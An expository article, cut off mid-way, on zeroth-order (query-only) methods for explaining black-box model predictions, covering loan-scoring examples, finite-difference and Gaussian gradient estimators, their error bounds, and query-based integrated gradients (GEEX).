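# Zeroth-order methods for explaining the predictions of black-box models

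## Explaining one prediction of a model that can only be queried

A zeroth-order method uses a function's output values but not its derivatives. The name comes from calculus, where a function's value counts as its zeroth derivative and its slope as the first. Engineers have long used such methods to optimise systems they cannot write down as equations. Machine learning researchers also use them to explain individual predictions, by finding which parts of an input drove a model's answer or what change to the input would have altered it. The explainer sends altered copies of the input to the model, records the outputs and works out an explanation from the differences. Each input sent, together with the output returned, counts as one query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries allowed for an explanation.

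### One loan application, two kinds of explanation

A bank might use a model to score loan applications. Each application is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), one per feature, such as income, existing debt or years in the current job. The model is a prediction function f that maps the list to a single number f(x), here the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. If a model chooses among several classes, f_c(x) is the score of class c. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same notation and allows f to be anything that returns a number, including a deep network or a collection of decision trees.

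Suppose the applicant earns £30,000, the model returns 0.40, and the bank lends only above 0.50. A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to this prediction. Most methods measure contribution relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of features. If the baseline is a typical applicant for whom the model returns 0.70, the attribution divides the difference of −0.30 among the features. It might assign −0.22 to income, −0.10 to debt and +0.02 to years in the job.

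A counterfactual is an input close to the original that receives a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the standard example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where a bank refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible. They note, however, that several counterfactuals can hold at once, and that the nearest is not always the most useful because some features are harder for a person to change than others.

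Neither explanation can replace the other, because the applicant cannot tell from the −0.22 how much more income would have been enough, and the bank cannot tell from the £45,000 how heavily debt weighed. Both also describe the model rather than the world. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual does not require knowledge of real causes, and Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions are causal only under assumptions about the data that rarely hold. For example, a raise might increase the applicant's score without making them more likely to repay.

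*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, points to two US statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, that require creditors to give reasons for refusing credit. Wachter and colleagues found no legally binding right to explanation in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. They recommended counterfactuals partly because a company can provide them without disclosing how its algorithm works.

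### Why the gradient may be out of reach

The gradient of f at x is the list of its partial derivatives, ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d). Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a neural network, backpropagation computes all d entries in one backward pass, which is why so many explanation methods start from the gradient. But backpropagation needs the network's weights, and methods that rely on such internals are called white-box. Someone with black-box access can query a model but can't see its weights, architecture or gradients.

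Often the owner keeps the model's internals private. As of December 2026, the strongest language models are proprietary, and outsiders reach them through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Wachter and colleagues list the usual motives for secrecy: protecting trade secrets, protecting other people's privacy, and preventing applicants from gaming the system.

Some models have no useful gradient to disclose. A decision tree might check whether income exceeds £32,000. Its score jumps at that threshold and is flat on either side, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Systems of hand-written rules behave the same way. This matters for lending in particular, because random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, were still among the best models for tabular data when Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) set out to explain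 them in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*. Raising income from £30,000 to £33,000 in a query crosses the threshold and reveals the jump, so comparing outputs is useful for trees even to someone who has the full source code.

If a pipeline rounds a number, looks up a record or picks one of several models before it computes the score, the chain rule fails at that step, even if the other steps are smooth. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, also give a practical reason to avoid gradients that do exist. The code that computes them depends on the software platform, whereas queries work the same way on every platform.

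### Scores, labels or only text

How much an explainer can learn from one query depends on what the model returns. With score access, the model returns class probabilities, so if another £1,000 of income moves the loan model's output from 0.40 to 0.41, the explainer can see the effect.

Label-only access hides that movement, because the label changes only when a query crosses the decision boundary. The model answers "refuse" at both £30,000 and £31,000. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used the classifier to label data, fitted a smooth model to those labels, and differentiated the smooth model instead. They used a Parzen-window classifier, in which nearby labelled points vote with weights that fall off with distance. The explanation is only as good as this approximation, and they caution that fitting one in high dimensions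 needs care.

When a model returns only text, the explainer must first turn that text into a number, for example by repeating the same prompt and counting how often an output appears. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates the probability of a token (the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step) as the share of repeated samples in which it appears, using up to 16 samples per prompt. That was enough for its statistical test of where a model came from, which needs only a rough ranking of probabilities. Attribution needs more precise estimates. With 16 samples, the estimate of a true probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125, which is larger than most of the contributions in the loan example. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 2,500 samples for every function value.

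Most language models that can only be queried do not return scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, depending on the provider. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) names OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI among the providers that supply them. Access can also differ within one model family. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) had to use Google's Gemini through the company's Vertex AI platform because the native Gemini API did not return log-probabilities.

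Querying a model has one advantage over inspecting its weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses how to audit AI systems, ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model but notes that the results of queries are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. A copy of the weights may leave out filters and other processing that surround the deployed model.

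### The white-box methods used for comparison

The simplest white-box explanation is the plain gradient itself:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

For an image, the entries form a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn over the pixels. Baehrens and colleagues had already defined explanations as gradients of a class probability in 2009, and their test on iris flowers shows why an explanation should be local. The model separated *Iris versicolor* from two other species mainly by petal size. The gradients pointed to petals smaller than those of *versicolor* for one species and larger for the other, a difference that a single importance score for the whole dataset would have hidden.

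The plain gradient has two well-known defects. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates one of them with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then saturates, meaning it stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient attributes nothing to x, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The effect of an applicant's income can saturate in the same way once the income is high enough that a little more makes no difference.

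The other defect is noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, shifted an image so slightly that a person could not see the change, and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

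σ sets the strength of the noise. They recommend 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged both by how the maps looked, since they had no ground truth to compare the maps with. Averaging also doesn't fix saturation, because around x = 2 in the example above, mild noise only produces more points where the slope is zero.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by summing gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

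$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. This illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Checking the total requires only f(x) and f(x′), so even someone who can only query the model for scores can do it.

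The user still has to choose a baseline, and the choice affects the result. With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0 and receives no credit, even if the model has correctly recognised a black ball on a white floor. For tabular data, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one, unless the user knows of better values. They also point out that a model may assign a blank image to some class with high confidence, in which case the image hardly represents an absence of information. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline along with the attribution map.

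Researchers commonly compare methods using two tests from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test removes pixels in order of attributed importance and records how fast the model's score falls. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a fast rise and a large area are better. Both tests aim to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, although removing pixels can itself create misleading evidence. The tests are still routinely used. For example, *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, offers these two as its faithfulness metrics for attributions.

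### Estimating a gradient or doing without one

Some zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient from differences between outputs and use it where a white-box method would use the exact gradient. Others don't estimate a gradient. Some of these cover parts of the input with random masks and average the results, as Petsiuk and colleagues do. Others fit a surrogate, a simple model that reproduces the black box's answers near one input, or search for a counterfactual by trial and selection. Liu and colleagues reserve the term "zeroth-order optimization" for algorithms that estimate gradients and class the rest as older derivative-free methods. In the wider sense, both groups are zeroth-order because they need only function values.

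They prefer gradient estimates because these scale better. One standard derivative-free solver, COBYLA, handles at most 65,536 variables in a common software package, fewer than the pixel values in one ordinary photograph. Scale matters less in explanation, where a method can group pixels into regions or treat a sentence as a few dozen words. The two families are also less distinct than their names suggest because, as Poché and colleagues observe, a gradient measures the effect of a perturbation as its size approaches zero.

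### From finite differences to explanations

The basic tool is gradient estimation by finite differences, which divides a change in output by the small change in input that caused it. Liu and colleagues trace it to work of the 1950s and 1980s. It reached deep learning through security research. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used it to build adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people barely notice but a classifier gets them wrong, when only a network's confidence scores are available. The main obstacle, which every later method has also faced, is the number of queries. An input to the image classifier Inception-v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, and estimating a single gradient takes two queries per value, or 536,406 in total. At ten milliseconds per query, that takes about an hour and a half. *ZOO* instead updates small batches of pixels, starting with the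 ones likely to matter most. For comparison, the text attributions in the library of Poché and colleagues typically take 10 to 100 forward passes.

Finding an adversarial example is nearly the same problem as finding a counterfactual. Both involve a small change that flips a prediction, but an attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, while an explainer wants it to be informative. This similarity made it easy to adapt attack methods for explanation. In 2019 Dhurandhar and colleagues, including Chen, adapted a contrastive method that had required exact gradients to use gradients estimated from class probabilities. The following year, the primer by Liu and colleagues named explanation as an application of zeroth-order optimisation, suited to "access-limited APIs or rule-based systems". In its example, a neural network rejects Alice's loan application. The method finds three changes that would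 together have led to approval, one of which is an average account age of 68 months instead of 52.

By 2022 the task was familiar enough to serve as a benchmark for new optimisers, as in *Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives* (2022). Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, then applied the idea to attribution by replacing the exact gradients in integrated gradients with estimates from queries. They proved that completeness still holds with enough samples.

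## Estimating a gradient from model outputs

When a model's output scores are available, finite differences can approximate the exact gradient. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the size and direction of the input changes and on the number of queries allowed.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct method, coordinate differences, changes each feature in turn. Let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and let σ be the smoothing radius, here simply the size of the change. The forward version is

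$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+\sigma e_i)-f(x)}{\sigma}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,d$$

A one-sided finite-difference estimate of the gradient takes d + 1 queries, one for the original input and one for each of the d features. The central version divides f(x + σe_i) − f(x − σe_i) by 2σ and takes 2d queries.

For example, let f(a, b) = 1/(1 + e^−(2a − b)), the sigmoid of 2a − b. At (0, 0), its score is 0.5 and its exact gradient is (0.5, −0.25). With a radius of 0.1, the model returns 0.5498 at (0.1, 0) and 0.4750 at (0, 0.1). Dividing each change in score by 0.1 gives a gradient estimate of (0.498, −0.250) from three queries.

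A smaller radius would bring the ratio closer to the derivative if the model returned exact scores. Suppose, though, that it rounds them to two decimals. With a radius of 0.01, all three queries return 0.50 and the estimated gradient is zero. With a radius of 0.1 they return 0.50, 0.55 and 0.48, and the estimate is (0.5, −0.2), which is crude but usable. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound the error of the forward version by

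$$\|\hat g-\nabla f(x)\| \le \frac{\sqrt d\,L\sigma}{2}+\frac{2\sqrt d\,\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes from point to point, and ε is the largest error in any returned score. The bound is lowest at σ = 2√(ε/L), which is about 0.2 for the rounded sigmoid. For central differences, the first term shrinks with σ² instead of σ, so they work with a larger radius when the scores are imprecise.

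### Random directions

For an image, d + 1 queries is usually too many. Moving all the features at once gives some information about every one of them from a single query. The two-point estimator draws q directions u_j at random from the unit sphere, the set of vectors of length 1, and averages the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{q\,\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[f(x+\sigma u_j)-f(x)\big]\,u_j$$

The estimate takes q + 1 queries, since all the differences share f(x). When σ is small, each difference divided by σ is close to the slope of f along u_j, and multiplying by u_j gives the part of the gradient along that direction. Averaged over the sphere, these parts equal 1/d of the gradient, so the estimate includes a factor of d to restore the scale.

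Dhurandhar and colleagues use this estimator for contrastive explanations, but their printed formula divides by the smoothing radius σ twice, once in front of the sum and once inside it. The correct form, given above, divides by σ only once. With a radius of 0.1, the printed formula would return gradients ten times too large. The primer by Liu and colleagues has a similar error, since it sums over several directions without dividing by the number of directions. Neither error changes the direction of the estimate, but either would give a search the wrong step size or an attribution the wrong total.

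In the sigmoid example, d = 2. The direction (0.6, 0.8) with radius 0.1 leads to the point (0.06, 0.08), where the score is 0.510. The slope along this direction is therefore about 0.1, and the estimate is 2 × 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16), which has the wrong sign for b. The direction (0.8, −0.6) gives a slope of about 0.55 and an estimate of (0.88, −0.66), which is too large in magnitude in both entries. The average of the two estimates is (0.50, −0.25), which matches the true gradient to two decimals.

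The average is so accurate because the two directions are at right angles and cover the plane evenly, which random directions seldom do. If the second direction had been (1, 0), the average would have been about (0.56, 0.08), and the sign for b would still have been wrong.

### The gradient of a smoothed function

Many methods draw each entry of u_j from a standard normal distribution instead:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\,\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[f(x+\sigma u_j)-f(x)\big]\,u_j,\qquad u_j\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

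The Gaussian estimator also takes q + 1 queries. It drops the factor d because Gaussian vectors have a typical length of √d rather than 1. The same radius σ therefore moves the input farther than in the sphere version. With σ = 0.1, an image of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values moves a distance of 0.1 under the sphere version and about 39 under the Gaussian version.

With more and more directions, the Gaussian estimate settles on the gradient of a smoothed function,

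$$F(x)=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[f(x+\sigma u)\big]$$

which is the average score over noisy copies of the input. The proof uses Stein's identity, a property of the normal distribution. Its density φ satisfies ∇φ(u) = −u φ(u). For a smooth function h that does not grow too fast, integration by parts then gives

$$\mathbb E[h(u)\,u] = -\int h(u)\,\nabla\varphi(u)\,du = \int \nabla h(u)\,\varphi(u)\,du = \mathbb E[\nabla h(u)]$$

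Now set h(u) = f(x + σu), whose gradient with respect to u is σ∇f(x + σu), and divide by σ:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb E\big[f(x+\sigma u)\,u\big]=\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\sigma u)\big]=\nabla F(x)$$

Subtracting f(x) from each score doesn't change this average, because u has mean zero. The sphere version has a similar target, with F defined as the average of f over a solid ball of radius σ.

For the sigmoid with σ = 0.1, the gradient of F at the origin is about (0.494, −0.247), only about 1% smaller than the unsmoothed gradient of (0.5, −0.25). With σ = 1 it is about (0.28, −0.14), and no number of queries will remove this bias. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimator to find which training examples influenced a language model, and notes that at a finite radius the estimator is generally biased for the unsmoothed gradient.

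SmoothGrad uses exact gradients to compute the average in the middle of the last equation. For a smooth model and the same σ, it converges to the same map as the Gaussian estimator.

A third route to the same target is the likelihood-ratio estimator, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, apply to images. It adds noise z_i with density p to the input and weights each score by the slope of the log-density:

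$$\hat g=-\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q} f(x+z_i)\,\nabla\ln p(z_i)\;=\;\frac{1}{q\,\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{q} f(x+z_i)\,z_i\quad\text{for } z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The estimator takes q queries, one per noisy copy. In the Gaussian case, with z = σu, it is the formula from Stein's identity, except that it does not subtract f(x). Cai and Wunder derive the same estimator and call it the search gradient. They treat the input as the centre of a noise distribution and ask how the average score changes when the centre moves. Only the density depends on the centre, so only the density has to be differentiated, and the derivation also covers models with jumps. The same noise vectors and log-density slopes can be reused for every input.

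### Removing the noise of one-point estimates

A one-point estimator uses each score with nothing subtracted from it. Its average is right, but its individual terms are very noisy. Each term contributes f(x + σu)u_i/σ to coordinate i, and since u_i has a standard deviation of 1, the noise is about f/σ per coordinate per sample. In the sigmoid example that is 0.5/0.1 = 5, ten times the larger entry of the gradient. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 10,000 queries. Shrinking the radius σ increases the noise, and Berahas and colleagues point out that the variance grows without bound as σ approaches zero.

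Almost all of this noise comes from the constant part of the score, which carries no information about the gradient. Even if a model returned 0.9 for every input, the one-point estimate would still be random. Subtracting f(x) removes the constant part and requires one extra query. The noise in the example then falls from 5 to about 0.75 for a and 0.6 for b, so about 225 directions give the accuracy that required 10,000 before.

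Mirrored pairs have the same effect. Each direction is used twice, forwards and backwards:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2q\,\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[f(x+\sigma u_j)-f(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

Pairing each direction u with its mirror image −u cancels the constant part of the score. It also cancels the effect of curvature, which raises or lowers both scores in a pair equally. Using q pairs takes 2q queries. The estimator's average is still ∇F, because u and −u are equally likely under the Gaussian.

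Researchers differ on whether to use a second query for each direction. *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (Lang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses forward differences when there is more than one direction, because q directions then need q + 1 queries instead of 2q. With a single direction, both methods need two queries, and the paper uses mirrored sampling. Cai and Wunder use mirrored sampling for their attributions. At a fixed query budget, mirroring allows only half as many directions, so it helps mainly when the radius is large enough for curvature to matter.

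### How the error depends on queries, features and radius

For the sphere version, the error bound in the primer by Liu and colleagues becomes

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat g-\nabla f(x)\|^2 = O\!\left(\frac dq\right)\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+O\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2d^2}{q}\right)+O(\sigma^2)$$

where O(·) leaves out constants such as the curvature of f. The d/q term comes from the random choice of directions. It remains even if f is perfectly linear and the radius is tiny, and only more directions reduce it. The middle term is the noise that curvature adds, which falls with more directions or a smaller radius. The final σ² is the bias from smoothing, on which extra queries have no effect. Dhurandhar and colleagues give a looser bound with (q + d)/q in place of d/q. That ratio never drops below 1, but this is a weakness of the bound and does not mean that the estimator stops improving.

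For a linear function, Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An Educated Guess* that the mean squared error with q Gaussian directions is exactly (d + 1)/q times the squared length of the gradient. They derive this for the weights of a neural network, but the algebra is the same for input features. For a photograph with d = 150,528 values and q = 1,000 directions, the expected squared error is about 150 times the squared length of the gradient.

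That sounds hopeless, but much of the error is in the length of the estimate, and a saliency map depends only on the relative sizes of its entries. The cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, ignores length. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average inner product of ĝ and ∇f is ‖∇f‖², and the mean squared length of ĝ is (1 + (d + 1)/q)‖∇f‖². Combining the two gives, for large d,

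$$\cos(\hat g,\nabla f)\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d+1}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d}}$$

| Input | Features d | Directions q | Ideal cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | 20 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image as 14 × 14 patches | 196 | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| Image as pixel values | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Image as pixel values | 150,528 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Image as pixel values | 150,528 | 150,528 | 0.71 |

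These values assume a linear function and exact scores. Curvature and rounding usually lower them, as similarities measured on real image classifiers show. For a single direction, the formula above gives about 1/√d, while *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) gives an expected similarity of √(2/(πd)), or about 0.8/√d. The formula above gives a higher value because it is close to a root mean square, which is larger than a plain mean.

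Once the query budget reaches d, coordinate differences estimate the gradient far more accurately than random directions do with a comparable number of queries. With 150,529 queries, they recover the gradient of a linear function exactly, whereas random directions reach a similarity of only 0.71. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random smoothing has no advantage over finite differences in standard optimisation algorithms. However, their guarantees exaggerate the gap. For 100 features, their bound calls for about 144,000 Gaussian directions to guarantee a relative error of at most one half with 90% probability. By the exact formula for a linear function, 404 directions are enough to reduce the root-mean-square error to one half.

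Scores that vary from one query to the next add another source of error. If each probability is estimated from 16 sampled texts, a finite-difference estimate with a radius of 0.1 has a standard error of about 1.8 when the probability is near 0.5. A larger radius or more queries can reduce this error. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) finds that querying in new directions tightens the error bound more than repeating queries at the same points. Both reduce the noise in the scores, but only new directions also reduce the noise from sampling directions.

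### Choosing better directions

Independent random directions overlap, so each new query partly repeats earlier measurements. In *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators*, Feng and Wang (2022) avoid this by drawing perpendicular directions and querying each as a mirrored pair. For small σ, the variance is (d/q − 1)‖∇f‖². This is zero when q = d, which is why the two perpendicular directions in the sigmoid example were enough.

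In a test function with 500 variables and a radius of 0.1, an estimate from 500 orthogonal directions had an error of 0.00028, against 0.038 for coordinate differences. Since the larger error is still less than 0.2% of the gradient's length, the improvement would hardly show in an explanation. The advantage over independent directions also shrinks when few directions are used. The ideal similarity with q orthogonal directions and d variables is about √(q/d). For 1,000 directions and 150,528 pixel values, this rounds to 0.08, the same as for independent directions. Measuring 1,000 randomly chosen pixel values exactly and setting the rest to zero does equally well on average, because coordinate directions are orthogonal too.

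According to *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021), the best gradient estimate obtainable from the queried outputs, measured by squared cosine similarity to the true gradient, is the true gradient's projection onto the space spanned by the queried directions. Orthogonal directions give this projection automatically, up to scale. When the directions overlap, a least-squares fit of a linear model to the scores recovers it, which connects gradient estimation to fitting surrogate models.

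The distribution of the directions matters less. Ma and Huang (2025) prove in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* that directions of fixed length minimize the variance of the two-point estimator. Points on a sphere, vectors of +1s and −1s, and randomly chosen coordinates all have fixed length, but Gaussian vectors do not. Replacing Gaussian vectors with fixed-length ones lowers the error factor from d + 1 to d − 1, a 2% reduction for 100 features.

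*On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) removes the bias by writing the exact slope as the difference ratio at one radius plus an infinite series of corrections at ever smaller radii. The estimator picks one correction at random and divides it by the probability of picking it, so that the average is exact. Versions with two to four queries have finite variance if the radii and probabilities are well chosen, but the variance of a one-query version can be infinite. Even the best version has a variance of about (d − 1)‖∇f‖² per direction. For images, this variance is a much larger problem than the bias, so removing the bias changes little.

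Lowering d helps much more. Lang and colleagues perturb a model's weights only within a small random subspace, so the variance depends on the dimension of the subspace. Grouping the pixels of an image into 196 patches does the same for an explanation, as the table shows, but it gives only one value per patch. Zhang and colleagues instead confine the noise in each query to a random block of the image. Hübotter and colleagues shape the directions with the activations inside the network, which someone with black-box access cannot see.

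### Decision trees and other step functions

Suppose a bank's model is a single rule that returns 1 (approve) if income exceeds 50, in thousands of pounds, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with an income of 45, a difference with a radius of 0.1 compares 0 with 0 and returns a slope of zero, which doesn't usefully describe the rule. Nor does the slope at an income of 49.95, where the same difference crosses the threshold and returns 1/0.1 = 10. A smaller radius that still crossed the threshold would return an even larger slope.

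Gaussian smoothing replaces the step with a ramp. With σ = 5, the smoothed score at income x is the probability that x plus noise exceeds 50:

$$F(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-50}{5}\right),\qquad F'(45)=\frac{\varphi(-1)}{5}\approx\frac{0.242}{5}\approx 0.048$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. If many applicants had incomes scattered around 45 with a standard deviation of 5, the model would approve about 16% of them. The slope of 0.048 means that moving the whole group up by a small amount would raise the approval rate by 4.8 percentage points per £1,000.

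The slope of 0.048 does not describe what would happen to this applicant, for whom an extra £1,000 would not change the decision but anything over £5,000 would. It also does not show which side of the threshold the applicant is on, since someone already approved at 55 gets the same value. The slope depends on the chosen radius, σ. It is 0.009 at σ = 2 and 0.035 at σ = 10, and it peaks when σ equals the distance to the threshold. An attribution based on such a slope should therefore state the radius, just as one based on integrated gradients should state the baseline.

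The estimate also converges slowly. At 45, the original score is 0, so subtracting it does not reduce the noise. In addition, 84% of the queries return 0 and contribute nothing. Reaching a standard error of 0.005 takes about 550 queries for this one feature.

Stein's identity does not hold for this step function, because integration by parts fails at a jump. SmoothGrad would average gradients of zero and return zero, while the likelihood-ratio estimator gives 0.048. Zhang and colleagues equate the two averages for any model that is differentiable almost everywhere, but that condition is too weak, because a step function meets it.

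The usual error bounds do not apply either. Dhurandhar and colleagues explain forests and boosted trees with the sphere version, but their bound requires a gradient that changes gradually, which no tree has. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) notes that similar bounds are possible for discontinuous functions under assumptions about the jumps. The sphere version also cannot detect a tree's threshold beyond its radius. At an income of 45, it needs a radius of more than 5 to detect the rule. Gaussian noise has no cut-off, so it will occasionally cross a threshold at any distance.

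## Saliency maps from estimated gradients

The most direct way to use an estimated gradient is to substitute it for the exact gradient in a white-box method. Cai and Wunder did this with integrated gradients and called their query-based version GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation). Zhang and colleagues used likelihood-ratio estimates in four kinds of saliency map. Both papers date from before 2025 and deal mainly with image classifiers. On some tests their maps scored higher than maps made from exact gradients, although Zhang and colleagues found that their estimates bore little resemblance to the exact gradients.

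### Why a raw gradient can miss a decisive feature

An estimated gradient shares the defects of the exact one, including saturation. Suppose a loan model scores applicants by income a and years in the job b, both on a scale where 0 is average:

$$f(a,b)=0.9\,s(a)+0.1\,s(b),\qquad s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The baseline is an applicant at −3 on both features, who scores 0.047. Another applicant, at (6, 0), scores 0.948. The two features don't interact, so the only sensible way to divide the rise of 0.90 is to attribute 0.855 to income and 0.045 to years in the job.

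The gradient at (6, 0) is (0.0022, 0.025), which makes years in the job look eleven times as important as income because the income term has saturated. Estimating the gradient from queries doesn't fix this. With a smoothing radius of 1, the Gaussian estimator converges to (0.0036, 0.021), and more queries reduce the variance of the estimate without correcting the misleading importances.

Cai and Wunder illustrate this with a sigmoid of one feature. The estimated gradient falls towards zero as the feature grows, even though the score depends only on that feature, so the size of the attribution is wrong. The ranking of features can also be wrong, but only if features saturate separately, as income does here. If a single sigmoid took a weighted sum of all the features, saturation would shrink every slope by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

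Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property "sensitivity". If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and receive different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Completeness guarantees this because it assigns the whole difference to the one feature that changed. The raw gradient is far from complete. Multiplying it by the distance from the baseline gives 0.02 for income and 0.075 for years in the job, a total of 0.095, but the score rose by 0.90. Sarpong and Commey note that the similar product of gradient and input is complete only for a linear model.

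### How GEEX builds a map

In the simplest version of GEEX, the explainer chooses m points on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and computes a likelihood-ratio estimate ĝ from n noisy queries around each:

$$\xi_i=\frac{x_i-x'_i}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat g_i\!\left(x'+\tfrac{j}{m}(x-x')\right)$$

This takes m × n queries, and the user has to decide how to split them. Using many points makes each estimate noisy, while using few makes the sum follow the path too coarsely. In the loan example, three evenly spaced points give income 0.804 instead of 0.855, even with exact gradients.

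Cai and Wunder avoid the choice by merging the two sums. Each query gets its own position on the path and its own noise:

1. Draw a position α_k uniformly between 0 and 1 and a noise vector ε_k from N(0, σ²I).
2. Query the model at x′ + α_k(x − x′) + ε_k.
3. Multiply the returned score by ε_k/σ².
4. Average the results over all n queries, and multiply entry i by x_i − x′_i.

In one formula,

$$\xi_i=\frac{x_i-x'_i}{n\,\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x'+\alpha_k(x-x')+\varepsilon_k\big)\,\varepsilon_{k,i}$$

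The positions now cover the whole path, so the spacing between points adds no error, and the only number left to choose is the total query budget. Cai and Wunder add that the gradient usually changes little between neighbouring positions, so queries at one position also help estimate the gradient at the others nearby.

Reusing the same noise for every image saves computation but not queries, since the model must still score each new image with each noise vector. It could also leave a similar spurious pattern in every map, because the constant part of the score multiplies the same noise each time. Cai and Wunder use mirrored pairs of noise vectors, which cancel the constant part.

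The white-box method GradientSHAP has almost the same structure as GEEX. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes GradientSHAP as sampling points between the baseline and the input, adding Gaussian noise, computing exact gradients at the resulting points, multiplying them by the difference between input and baseline, and averaging the results. If the model is smooth and both methods use the same baseline and noise, GEEX should converge to the same map as GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP is therefore a closer comparison for GEEX than standard integrated gradients, which adds no noise.

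For large images, Cai and Wunder also blur the noise before using it, so that neighbouring pixels change together. They reason that adjacent pixels form edges and textures, and that changing them together is more likely to remove a whole pattern. The formula still treats the noise as independent, however. By Stein's identity, the estimate then settles on

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]=C\,\nabla F(x)$$

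where C holds the correlations between the noise at different pixels and F is the score smoothed with this noise. Each entry becomes a weighted sum of the gradient at one pixel and its neighbours, so the map shows a blurred gradient. Cai and Wunder acknowledge a trade-off between useful and correct explanations and recommend blurring only for inputs with many features.

### What completeness means for an estimate

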